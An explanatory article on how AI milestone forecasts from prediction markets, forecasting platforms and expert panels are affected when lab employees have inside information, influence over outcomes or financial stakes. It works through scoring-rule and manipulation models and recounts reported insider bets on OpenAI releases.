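# Forecasting AI milestones when forecasters work for the labs that decide them

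## AI milestone forecasts and the position of lab staff

An AI milestone is a specified event in the development of artificial intelligence, such as a company releasing a model, a system reaching a certain score on a test, or a firm announcing that it has built artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely a system that can do most of the work people do). Governments, investors and researchers want to know when such events will happen. They can consult prediction markets, where people bet on the answer, forecasting platforms, which collect probabilities from volunteers and score them for accuracy, and research groups, which survey panels of experts.

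People who work for the companies that develop leading AI models (lab staff) can take part in all of these. Unlike ordinary participants, some of them know the outcome before anyone else does, and some can change it. Many also hold shares or jobs whose value depends on what the rest of the world expects of AI.

### How the forecasts work

Kalshi, a prediction market supervised by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, sells contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a contract's price serves as a forecast. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing in a cryptocurrency wallet that displays Kalshi's contracts, gives the rule for one of them. The contract resolves to yes if OpenAI announces by December 31, 2029 that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is the only source for the outcome. The undated listing shows 44% for that deadline, 26% for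 the end of 2027 and 15% for the end of 2026.

A price of 44 cents on a contract that pays $1 can be read as a 44% chance because the price is a rough average of what traders believe, weighted by how much each will stake. A trader who thinks the true chance is 60% expects to collect 60 cents on average for every 44 cents paid, so they buy and push the price up. A trader who thinks it is 30% sells and pushes the price down, and it settles where the money on the two sides balances.

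It is only rough, because other things get into the price. A dollar that arrives in three years is worth less than a dollar today. At 4% interest, and if the exchange pays nothing on the money in the meantime, a contract with a true 44% chance is worth about 39 cents. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, count this locked-up capital among the weaknesses of markets on distant questions, along with thin trading, which lets one rich trader move the price. (Theirs is a review from the research organisation RAND, and by its own account language models drafted most of the text.)

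Users of forecasting platforms submit probabilities instead of trading. Metaculus, a large platform, publishes the median of its users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. If five equally weighted users answer 20%, 30%, 35%, 60% and 95%, the median is 35%, and it would still be 35% if the last user went up to 99.9%. This limits how much one lab employee can move the published forecast. An employee who knows for certain that a release is coming can keep buying on a prediction market until the price nears a dollar or the money runs out, but has only one vote in a median, as does an employee who is lying.

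In Metaculus' best-known kind of question, forecasters predict a date. In late 2026, the forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030, with about 1,900 forecasters. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a copy of the question with the same criteria. A single software system has to meet several of them, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio and judges are told to ask hard questions. Under Metaculus' competition rules (2025), the company has the final say on how every question resolves, and an algorithm that measures accuracy normally determines the prizes.

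An expert panel differs from both because somebody picks its participants. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts who answer five or six questions about once a month for the Forecasting Research Institute. Twenty of them work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. In April and May 2026 the institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert answer as 80%, and the median year for that agreement, if it happens at all, as 2050. Someone who held both median views would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), not 50%.

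These questions all use the label AGI, but the panel's central date is twenty years later than the one on Metaculus. Some of that gap may reflect real disagreement, but much of it probably exists because the questions describe different events. The Kalshi contract requires a statement from OpenAI, while the Metaculus question requires a system that passes tests. The panel's question, from LEAP, requires a system that is on sale, beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs at most five times as much as human labour. OpenAI therefore decides the outcome of the Kalshi contract, while the panelists decide the LEAP question by vote, so the lab staff on the panel forecast an event that they also, in a small way, judge.

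### Rewarding honest numbers

A forecaster with nothing to gain from accuracy may answer carelessly or to make an impression. Murphy and colleagues therefore tie rewards to proper scoring rules. Under these formulas, a forecaster who can't affect the event gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

The simplest scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes that a model has an 80% chance of release by March, and reports that probability. If the model is released by then, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it isn't, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The expected score is therefore 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 95% raises the expected score to about 0.18, and hedging down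 to 60% raises it to 0.20.

This is no accident of the numbers. If the true probability is p, the expected score works out as

(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term (f − p)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when the forecaster reports p. The term p(1 − p) is the uncertainty in the event itself, which doesn't depend on the forecast. But the argument assumes that the forecaster can't change p. An employee who can move p towards 0 or 1 can also reduce p(1 − p), so the scoring rule then rewards influencing the event as well as reporting honestly.

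### Information, influence and stake

The word "insider", which people tend to use for anyone at an AI company, covers several things that can occur separately and that affect a forecast in different ways.

Inside information means facts that bear on the outcome and that an employer or other source holds in confidence. A launch date on an internal calendar is a clear example. Knowing the date makes an employee's forecast more accurate, but if the employee trades on it in a market, the winnings come from traders who hadn't seen the calendar.

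Influence over the outcome is the power to make the event more or less likely, and it doesn't require secret information. A reviewer who can delay a launch has influence even if the planned date is public.

Someone with a stake in what others believe can gain even if those beliefs are wrong. A person who bets on a release gains when it happens, but a shareholder gains when investors think progress is fast, whether or not it is, and can sell long before anyone finds out. It isn't obvious which way this stake biases forecasts, because a belief that AGI is near can help a company raise money and hire, but can also attract regulators. Forecasters also have reputations to protect, so someone who has publicly predicted 2027 will be reluctant to answer 2040 in a survey.

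Sarma and colleagues warn that people with stakes in AI companies may have reason to distort market prices to shape the story about timelines. This warning is about motive, not an observed case. They also note that the firms that invest most in AI often make the boldest claims about its timing, so their spending can't count as independent support for those claims.

There is some evidence that lab executives' claims influence other people's forecasts. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panelists how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), panelists with high forecasts often cited a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one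 of them, and took it as strong evidence. Panelists with low forecasts mostly didn't mention the remark or dismissed corporate pronouncements. It is unclear from the panelists' written reasons whether the remark raised anyone's forecast or only supported a forecast they already had.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey that asked about the valuations of technology companies, and a lab employee on the panel might own shares in a company being forecast. LEAP pays experts about 167 dollars per survey, which is little compared with the value of a block of shares. But one answer among several hundred hardly moves a median, so panelists have only a weak motive to distort their forecasts to influence the market. Optimism about one's own employer seems a likelier problem than deliberate distortion.

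Kalshi, a prediction-market exchange, has *Source Agency Trading Prohibitions* that separately bar employees of the organisation whose statements settle a contract, people with material non-public information about the contract, and people able to influence the outcome. The rules do not separately bar people with a stake in what others believe.

### Who controls the milestone

How much influence lab staff have depends on the event. A single company decides some milestones, and the standard example is a model release. Under Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE* terms, the contract pays if a named company releases a named model to the public before a given date. A release to only some paying members counts, but a closed beta test doesn't. The company is also the source for the outcome, so it controls both the event and the evidence for it. Opening the model to a few subscribers one evening earlier can change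 the outcome from no to yes.

An announcement of AGI leaves even more to the company, because it needs no new product. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* gives the terms of a contract that pays if any company officially announces it has achieved AGI. The announcement must claim AGI explicitly; "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" don't count. Any publicly traded company qualifies, as does any private one that at least two of the named news outlets have covered. Nobody has to check that the claim is true. The price for "before 2030" in that undated listing was 71%, and a good part of it must reflect the chance that some company will be willing to make the claim. Kalshi has also written terms for a contract on whether xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind will pause development, which is again the company's decision.

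Labs only partly control benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL* pays according to which company's model has the highest average coding score on the website LiveBench at 10 a.m. on a set date. An outside organisation keeps the ranking. A company chooses when to release a model for testing, but it can't choose what the model is able to do, and a rival can take first place by launching a better model the night before. LEAP has a similar question about FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems. Forecasters predict the highest accuracy any AI model will have reached by a certain date, and Epoch AI, the research group that developed the test, reports the result. The institute can adjust or throw out the result if there is evidence that test problems leaked into a model's training and raised its score substantially.

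A lab can delay a milestone more easily than it can bring one about. It can hold a score down for a while by keeping a good model back, but it can't produce a high score on demand. Similarly, it can always delay a release, but an early launch requires a model that works. A bet on "no" is therefore easier for an employee to rig than a bet on "yes". Announcements are the exception, since a company can make or withhold them at will.

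No single company decides AI's effects on the whole economy. LEAP asked how much the number of US jobs in white-collar, blue-collar and service occupations will have changed by the start of 2028 and of 2031, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data. White-collar work is represented by six occupations, including lawyers and software developers, which together had about 4.53 million jobs in May 2024. A 1% change in that total is about 45,000 jobs, more than any lab employee could bring about to make a forecast come true. Knowing what next year's model can do helps only modestly, because thousands of employers have yet to decide how to use it. On these questions, lab staff therefore differ from other forecasters mainly in their stake in what others believe.

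### Engineers, researchers and executives

Lab staff also differ among themselves. Consider a company with a model due in the spring.

A lab's release engineers know the launch day shortly in advance. They also know which customers will get access and at what hour, which is the detail that decides a contract on a release date. They can delay a launch by reporting a fault, but they can't order a launch. They may know no more than a well-read outsider about where AI will stand in 2030.

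Researchers who train a model see its test results well before the public does. They can forecast its benchmark scores closely, and they influence those scores through what they train it on and how they run the tests. They usually don't set its release date. Their forecasting advantage is short-lived because it comes mostly from knowing a model that everyone will soon be able to try.

Executives set release dates, can call a pause and choose how announcements are worded. They know about budgets, plans and what their managers tell them about progress, so their knowledge is broad but often second-hand, and they may be the last to hear about a new fault. They have the largest stake of any staff because they tend to hold more shares, speak to lawmakers for the company and have made public predictions.

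An employee's participation makes a forecast better if it informs outsiders as well as bringing the forecast closer to the outcome. An engineer who knows the launch date, can't move it and earns money only by being accurate does both. An executive who bets on an AGI announcement and then makes one also moves the price towards the outcome, but outsiders learn nothing about the technology. The issue has already arisen in practice. The Information reported that four accounts made over 13,000 dollars between them on the timing of an OpenAI release in December 2025, and a Google engineer has since faced prosecution over bets on company data. Most employees fall between the engineer and the executive, with some knowledge, some leverage and some shares, and an outsider who sees only the price can't tell which of these moved it.

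## Why a forecaster who can change the outcome may do so

An employee who can delay a launch can turn a fair bet into a sure win. Suppose a contract on whether a company will release a model by 31 March trades at 70 cents, and the chance of a release without interference is in fact 70%. A "no" share then costs 30 cents, and the employee buys 10,000 of them for $3,000. If nobody interferes, the bet gains nothing on average, because a 30% chance of gaining $7,000 offsets a 70% chance of losing $3,000. If the employee holds the launch back past the deadline, the shares pay $10,000, a gain of $7,000.

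Delaying a launch also has drawbacks for the employee, such as extra work, lost reputation or the risk of dismissal. How large these drawbacks must be, in dollars, to deter them depends on when they must act. If they have to commit before anyone knows whether the launch would have slipped anyway, drawbacks worth more than 7,000 dollars make the plan a loss. If they can wait until the last day and interfere only if the model is ready, they face the drawbacks in just 70% of cases, so it takes 10,000 dollars to deter them (7,000 ÷ 0.7). The 10,000-dollar figure also applies to an employee who bought the shares without planning to interfere, because once the model is ready, a delay would turn a 3,000-dollar loss into a 7,000-dollar gain.

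On a platform that uses Brier scores, where lower is better, an employee who honestly reports a 70% chance that a milestone will be reached on time has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who forecasts 0% and then delays the milestone scores a perfect 0. To deter someone who commits to the delay early, the personal harm from causing it must outweigh a gain of 0.21 points. The threshold rises to 0.30 points for someone who can wait to see whether a delay is needed, because they would have to cause one only 70% of the time. If a platform paid 1,000 dollars per point, these thresholds would be 210 and 300 dollars. Over a contest of 50 questions, delaying one milestone improves the average score by only 0.0042. In a market, by contrast, an employee who buys twice as many shares gets roughly twice the reward for the same delay.

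The employee's gain in the launch example is only approximate, because buying shares raises their price. A commenter in the forum discussion *Prediction Markets are for Outcomes Beyond Our Control* imagines a market on whether the commenter will write a post the next day. At a price of 1%, a winning bet returns about a hundred times the stake, but once purchases have raised the price to 50%, it only doubles the money. If the "no" price in the launch example climbs steadily from 30 to 60 cents as the employee buys the 10,000 shares, the employee pays 45 cents on average and gains 5,500 dollars instead of 7,000.

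### Two colleagues and one market

A launch usually depends on more than one person. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models two people, Alice and Bob, who can both bet on an outcome they jointly decide. Each starts with a private signal, 0 or 1. *Trading On A Rigged Game*, a fuller version of the work, suggests reading the signal as whether an employee believes they can finish their share of a product in time for its launch.

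Trading comes first. The price starts at 0.5. Alice moves it to a level of her choosing, and Bob may then move it again. They trade with an automated market maker, which pays each trader for improving on the price they found. In the quadratic version, which is a Brier score turned into a payment, a trader who moves the price from a to b earns

(v − a)² − (v − b)²,

where v is the outcome.

Alice and Bob then each choose 1 (deliver on time) or 0 (don't), and v is the average of their choices, so it is 0, ½ or 1. Neither action costs anything, and someone who has traded can ignore their signal. By assumption, Bob follows his signal if he hasn't traded.

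We can solve the game by working backwards. Once Alice has raised the price above 0.5, she earns more the higher the outcome is, so she will deliver regardless of her signal. Bob can infer this from the price. If he delivers too, the outcome is 1, so he moves the price to 1. If he holds back, the outcome is 0.5, so he moves the price back to 0.5. His profit depends on how far Alice's price is from the price he moves it to.

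| Price Alice leaves | Bob's profit if he delivers | Bob's profit if he holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.0900 | 0.0400 |
| 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.80 | 0.0400 | 0.0900 |

Alice wants the highest price at which Bob will still deliver, so she stops at 0.75. Bob then delivers and pushes the price to 1. The market maker pays Alice 0.1875 and Bob 0.0625, and the two never have to communicate. If Alice thinks Bob's signal is probably 0, she lowers the price to 0.25 instead, Bob pushes it to 0, and neither of them delivers.

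The final price in this equilibrium is exactly right, so the market would score perfectly on accuracy. But the price provides almost no information about whether the project could have been ready.

The result changes only if Bob is very likely not to trade. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that his signal is 1. If he is certain not to trade, her best price is her honest estimate of the outcome, 0.875 (½ from her own delivery, plus half of 75% from his). An outsider who knows the set-up can then work out Alice's signal from her price, as long as that signal told her something about Bob's. But in this example, 0.75 remains her best price until the chance that Bob won't trade passes about 95%. In another of Chakraborty and Das's examples, with a logarithmic scoring rule and a much less certain Alice, the switch comes at 83%.

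Chakraborty and Das also sketch what happens when other people help decide the outcome but don't trade. The same two kinds of equilibrium still exist, but the incentive to manipulate is likely to be weak when each person has only a small effect on the outcome.

The collusion between Alice and Bob looks like a worst case because their actions cost them nothing. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) studies a similar market in which two employees choose each week between high and low effort on a project, and high effort carries a private cost or reward. As long as that cost or reward stays within a certain range, the employees work exactly as hard as they would have without the market, and they report honestly. Betting can distort their work when neither choice costs more than the other. The same logic explains the 7,000-dollar threshold.

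### Optimists against pessimists

Alice and Bob end up on the same side, but real colleagues often disagree about whether a project will be on time. In *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) studied a market on a company deadline where employees disagree in this way. Each employee can push the chance of success up or down, and each further push of the same size takes more effort than the last. Employees push toward the outcome they bet on, so some of their effort is wasted cancelling out the effort of those who bet the other way.

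Traders' opposing pushes on the outcome usually don't cancel completely. Ottaviani and Sørensen consider two equally risk-averse traders, each of whom pushes harder the further the market price is from their own estimate. If one puts the chance of success at 40% and the other at 10%, the price is about 21%. That is 19 points from the optimist's estimate and 11 from the pessimist's, so the optimist pushes harder, and the project becomes more likely to succeed than it would have been without a market. When the price is above 50 cents, the pessimist has the wider gap, so in a market at 70 cents, as in the launch example, the net push is towards delay.

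An executive who opens such a market to learn about a project also changes the project. Ottaviani and Sørensen model this effect but leave measuring its size in practice to later work.

### Paying people not to do harm

A company that runs its own forecasting contest could try to set the payments so that forecasters don't profit from, for example, sabotaging a product release. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) characterised the proper scoring rules that never reward a forecaster for harming the sponsor.

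A bonus for success can remove a forecaster's financial reason to sabotage a product. Suppose a forecaster earns $1,000 minus $1,000 times their Brier score. Someone who forecasts a 0% chance that the product ships earns $1,000 if it slips and nothing if it ships, so they have a reason to sabotage it. If the company pays every forecaster another $1,000 when the product ships, this person earns $1,000 either way. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so it gives nobody a new reason to misreport.

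The bonus is expensive because the sponsor has to pay it to every forecaster who could do damage. The market maker in Alice and Bob's game, by contrast, pays only for improvements on the last price, so its total payout doesn't grow with the number of traders. Shi and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any mechanism for n forecasters that never rewards harm costs the sponsor on the order of n times as much as one that sometimes does.

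A bonus for shipping has a second drawback at an AI company, because it also rewards a safety tester for keeping quiet about a fault. The company sometimes ought to want a delay. Shi and colleagues extend their analysis to cases where the sponsor's interests are uncertain and find a similar overpayment. All of this assumes that the sponsor cares about the launch, but a public exchange has no particular reason to pay a lab's staff to ship on time.

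### Experts who care about the decision

A forecaster who does not influence the event may still misreport its probability, because someone will act on the forecast. In the running example in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011), a mayor has to decide whether to hold a ceremony in the park or a banquet hall, and asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if the ceremony goes there.

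Suppose a mayor will rent a hall if the forecast chance of rain is above 40%, and the forecaster gets a 20-dollar kickback if the mayor does. The forecaster believes the chance is 35%, and the fee for the forecast is 100 dollars minus 100 times the Brier score. Reporting 41% instead of 35% lowers the expected fee by 36 cents (100 × 0.06²) but brings in the kickback.

Boutilier proposes a compensation rule, under which the payment and the forecaster's private benefit add up to a proper score. Here the mayor could pay the forecaster an extra 20 dollars whenever the forecast sends the ceremony to the park. The forecaster then gets 20 dollars wherever the ceremony takes place, and can earn more only by being accurate.

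This requires the mayor to know the exact size of the kickback. With only a rough estimate, the mayor can't guarantee an honest answer, but Boutilier derives limits on how far the forecaster will misreport and how much worse the decision can get. A score that penalizes errors more heavily around the 40% threshold tightens these limits, because a small lie can change the decision only near that threshold.

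The remedy looks much less practical for lab staff. Suppose a government will require licences for AI training if forecasters put the chance of some dangerous capability above 50%, and a lab employee expects licensing to reduce the value of their shares by $100,000. The government would have to pay the employee $100,000 for a forecast that triggers the rule, and it would have to know what the employee owns to get the amount right.

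Such stakes can also harm a market. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues note that the stakes may cause distrust, since traders who suspect that somebody is trying to sway a decision have less reason to learn from the price.

Even an expert with no outside interest can come to prefer one decision because of how the score works. For example, a company is choosing between two launch plans, and an expert believes that plan A has a 70% chance of success and plan B only 5%. The company will pick the plan with the better forecast and score the expert on that plan alone. If the expert reports honestly, the company picks A and the expert's expected Brier score is 0.21 (lower is better). But if the expert reports 0% for A and a truthful 5% for B, the company picks B and never checks the false forecast for A. Plan B almost certainly fails, as forecast, so the expert's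 expected score is about 0.05.

Hudson (2024) shows in *Joint Scoring Rules* that competition can remove this incentive. If the company scores several experts against each other, so that one's gain is another's loss, an expert no longer benefits from steering the company towards a predictable plan, because the rivals benefit from the predictability too.

### When the forecast itself moves the event

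Alice and Bob had to act at work to change the outcome, but some forecasts change it just by being public. If a well-known forecaster announces that a rival's model is almost certain to come out in March, a company may hurry its own launch into March. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) counts such a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that the published number equals the chance of the event once everyone has reacted to the forecast.

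Suppose the fixed point for a March launch is 60%, and every 10 points added to the published forecast raise the real chance by 3 points. A forecaster who wants the best expected Brier score should publish 67.5%, not 60%. The real chance becomes about 62%, so the forecast is about five points too high.

This happens because the forecaster can now also shrink the p(1 − p) part of the expected Brier score. Raising the forecast from 60% to 61% raises the real chance to 60.3%. The 0.7-point misreport worsens the expected score by only 0.00005, while the event's probability moves slightly further from 50%, which improves the score by 0.0006. The forecaster can keep improving the score by exaggerating more, until the two effects balance. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, aside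 from forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%.

They also show that, for the Brier score on a yes-or-no question, the error is at most the forecast's influence (0.3 in the example) times the distance between the forecast and 50%. With the same influence and a fixed point of 79%, the forecast with the best expected score is 100%, but the real chance is then 85%, an error of 15 percentage points.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, finds the same incentive to give extreme forecasts when an event's probability moves towards the forecast. The incentive reverses when extreme forecasts make events less certain, as when voters stay at home because their candidate looks sure to win. Chan suggests auditing forecasters and penalising them for misreporting. In the 60% example, an expected penalty equal to the square of the misreport lowers the forecaster's best report from 67.5%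 to about 62%. Replacing the score with a flat fee and keeping the audits removes the exaggeration altogether. But the auditors need a way to tell what the forecaster should have reported, and if they had a good one, they would have little need for the forecaster.

#### Why the fix works only for yes-or-no questions

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. The error depends on how much the forecaster gains by shifting the event relative to how sharply the score penalizes a misreport. Under an exponential scoring rule, the penalty is K times the gain at every probability, and the error equals the influence divided by K. With an influence of 0.3 and K = 30, the error is one percentage point.

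The drawback is that the stakes are very uneven. With K = 30, the penalty for the same small misreport is about 3.3 million (e¹⁵) times larger at 75% than at 25%. A misreport that costs the forecaster one cent at 25% would cost about $33,000 at 75%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every proper scoring rule with such small errors has this defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, so a different formula wouldn't help much.

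The fix also doesn't tell the forecaster which fixed point to choose when there are several. In one of their examples, a newspaper's forecast of a bank run affects whether readers withdraw their money, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. The rule rewards either the lowest or the highest forecast most, so even an honest forecaster might have good reason to publish the number that makes the run likely.

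The fix fails when a question has three or more possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, the possible forecasts lie along a line, and the designer only has to make the penalties rise steeply enough along it. If the answers are a launch in the first quarter, in the second quarter or later, the possible forecasts fill a triangle. Contour lines on this triangle join forecasts that would earn the same expected score if they were honest. When a forecaster misreports by moving along a contour, the penalty outweighs the gain from shifting the event only if the contour curves tightly. Keeping the error tiny everywhere would require every contour to curve tightly, but the contours lie one inside another, so the outer ones are too wide to do so.

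Some error in the reported probabilities remains under any proper scoring rule, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when the forecaster's influence on the outcome is small, the error grows at least in proportion to that influence. Splitting a three-way question into yes-or-no questions doesn't remove the error if one person answers them all and the probabilities must sum to 1, because the total score is itself a proper score for the three-way question. The researchers also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes and a Brier-type score, and the distance between the reported and the real probabilities averaged 0.10.

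Both the problem and the fix concern a forecaster whose own forecast affects the event. If many people set the published forecast together, each has little influence over it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a market of small traders settles close to a fixed point, and the same should hold for a median of hundreds of forecasts.

Large traders may be able to move a market's price for weeks. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) reports a field experiment that randomly shocked prices in 817 markets. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later, and they were smaller in markets with more traders, more trading or an outside source of probabilities. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) adds that prices may affect real events, at least in politics, where polls are known to sway voters. It is much less clear whether a market price has ever changed an AI company's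 plans.

### A real launch decision

People do change outcomes for money when it is easy. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studied a contract on the prediction market Polymarket that paid out if the price of Bitcoin rose over a five-minute window. A trader could buy the contract, then buy enough Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the price above its starting level. After the contract launched in February 2026, net order flow on the exchange Binance in the final ten seconds jumped by about 50%. Part of the resulting price movement reversed almost at once, which would not be expected if real news had caused it.

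Dai and colleagues class some windows as manipulated. When a late push in these windows ran against a side with a 90% to 100% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. They count 821 accounts that made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows over two months, though they picked out these accounts by their profits and couldn't observe intent. In August, Polymarket switched to an average price, which it soon began taking over the final 60 seconds. The 921 accounts that fit the same description in the 79 days before the switch made $7.4 million in that period and $8,000 in the 79 days after.

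A launch deadline has the same weakness as the original contract, because a small action at the last moment can decide the outcome. If the company plans to launch on 30 March, a two-day delay is enough to miss the deadline. If it plans to launch on 10 March, the employee has to hold the model back for three weeks while colleagues investigate the supposed fault. Manipulation was also easier for the Bitcoin traders, who had no colleagues, used anonymous accounts and could try again every five minutes.

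Sharing the decision gives a launch only limited protection. In Chakraborty and Das's model the outcome is an average, so adding people dilutes everyone's influence. A launch works more like a chain of approvals, in which any one person can say no, so each added approver is another person who could cause a delay. Colleagues can, however, overrule a bad objection. *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (2026) uses Δq(a) for the change in the outcome's probability that a trader's action causes, and the trader's average gain from acting depends on this change. A reviewer whose objection raises the chance of delay from 30% to 50% gains an average of 2,000 dollars from the 10,000 "no" shares, rather than the 7,000 they would gain if the objection made delay certain.

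A gain of 7,000 dollars is small next to a salary. For an engineer on 300,000 dollars a year (an assumed figure), a 2.3% chance of losing one year's pay cancels it, and a 3.3% chance cancels the 10,000-dollar incentive of someone who can wait until the last day. Limits on position size reduce the gain further, to 700 dollars with a cap of 1,000 shares. Borrowing increases it, since an employee who could trade with five times their own capital could buy 50,000 shares with the same 3,000 dollars. Thin trading makes the price easier to move, but it mostly protects the outcome, because a large order moves the price against the trader and uses up the profit.

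Sabotage also seems rare in the stock market, where far more money is at stake. *Market Sabotage is Rare*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, finds very few cases of people who bet against a company and then attacked it. In one, from 2002, a systems administrator at PaineWebber planted destructive code after buying options that would pay if the share price fell. He lost money, and then the authorities caught him. The survey may understate the problem because it can't include undetected cases. The post makes an exception for events that are much easier to influence than a company's share price, and a launch date is surely one of them. A two-day delay may decide the whole contract without affecting the company's value.

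So deliberate sabotage of a launch for a few thousand dollars seems unlikely. Borderline judgements are more worrying. Suppose a tester who holds "no" shares finds a fault on 29 March that some competent people would let pass and others would want to fix first. Either choice is easy to defend, so the tester can choose delay with little risk of losing their job and salary. They may not even notice that the bet has influenced them.

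An employee can also make the same 7,000 dollars more easily, without delaying anything. Someone who learns on 25 March that the launch has already slipped can buy the same 10,000 shares at 30 cents.

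## The bets on OpenAI's releases and the dismissal of an employee

An employee who merely bets on a known launch date needs to hide only the trade. Polymarket trades are all recorded on a public blockchain under the trader's wallet address, a long string of characters, instead of a name. Anyone can see that someone used a previously unused wallet to bet thousands of dollars on an OpenAI launch the day before it happened, but not who owns the wallet.

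Outsiders have found dozens of suspicious bets on OpenAI's plans, and OpenAI has dismissed an employee for using its confidential information in connection with prediction markets. No public evidence links that employee to any particular bet.

### Three sets of bets

The earliest well-known bet was on whether Sam Altman would return as OpenAI's chief executive. Two days after the board dismissed him in November 2023, someone using a new wallet placed a large bet that he would, made over $16,000 when he did, and never used the wallet to bet again. Wired described the trade in a February 2026 article, which Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes at length. An employee might have known how the negotiations to bring Altman back were going, but newspapers were also reporting on them that weekend, so the bet didn't require inside information.

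OpenAI launched a web browser in October 2025. According to Matt Saincome, who runs the financial data company Unusual Whales, 13 wallets that had never traded before bet $309,486 on the right outcome in the 40 hours before the launch. That is an average of nearly $24,000 per wallet, a lot for this kind of market. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, counted 17,425 settled Polymarket contracts on corporate disclosures, such as launch dates and mergers. Only about a tenth attracted $50,000 or more in total trading.

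The 13 wallets would have made a combined profit of about $34,000 if they paid 90 cents a share, or $309,000 if they paid 50 cents. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) also mentions the browser launch, but describes a single trader who appeared to know about it in advance. Both descriptions could be right, since one person can open any number of wallets.

The bets of December 2025 were smaller. The Information found a handful of accounts that had bet, within about a week, that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. If it had released the model three days later, the accounts would have lost their bets. Four of them won just over $13,000 in total, or a little more than $3,000 each.

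### What OpenAI confirmed

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, told staff about the dismissal in a message in early 2026. Simo wrote that the employee had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)". After Wired learned of the dismissal, spokesperson Kayla Wood said OpenAI's policies forbid employees to use its confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. Wired called the dismissal the first confirmed case of a large technology company firing someone over such trades.

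OpenAI withheld the employee's name and the details of the trades. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* adds only that the company hadn't answered a request for comment by publication. The public doesn't know which event the employee bet on, when, or for how much. Simo's phrase "in connection with" could even describe someone who told a friend a launch date and never traded. The same article reported the dismissal and the 13 browser wallets, but the two may be unrelated.

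The dismissal is better evidence of insider trading than any wallet's bets, because OpenAI can check which employees knew a release date and when they learned it, while an outsider with a list of wallet addresses can't. But the evidence is weaker because OpenAI investigated its own employee and published none of its findings.

As Wood described it, the policy is about inside information. It doesn't by itself stop employees from using public knowledge to bet on a launch, even if they could delay that launch, though other OpenAI rules might.

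Few later cases at AI companies have become public. In the clearest, US authorities charged a Google engineer over Polymarket bets on the company's search data, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026). Saincome believes such trading is happening "all over the place". That may be true, but employers have little reason to publicise a dismissal, and Wired learned of the OpenAI dismissal from an internal message.

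### How Unusual Whales picked out wallets

Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. The positions concerned Altman's job and the release dates of products such as GPT-5, OpenAI's browser and the video generator Sora. Unusual Whales considered factors including the account's age, its trading history and the size of the stake.

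These criteria make sense. An employee who knows a secret launch date has a reason to open a new account, so that nobody can connect the bet with earlier ones. The account will have little or no history, because the employee's advantage covers only a few events. The stake will probably be large, because there may not be another chance. A regular gambler is more likely to have an old account with many small bets on varied subjects.

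The 60 wallets had 77 flagged positions between them, with at least one each, so at least 43 had just one. This looks like trading by people who each knew one secret, but the criteria partly produce the pattern, because a wallet with a long history was less likely to be flagged.

Luck can also produce a suspicious record. Suppose 500 new wallets each bet on some launch at 20 cents, and none of their owners has inside information. If the price is fair, about 100 of them will collect five times their stake, and many will never trade again. Someone who looks only at the winners will find about 100 wallets with perfect records.

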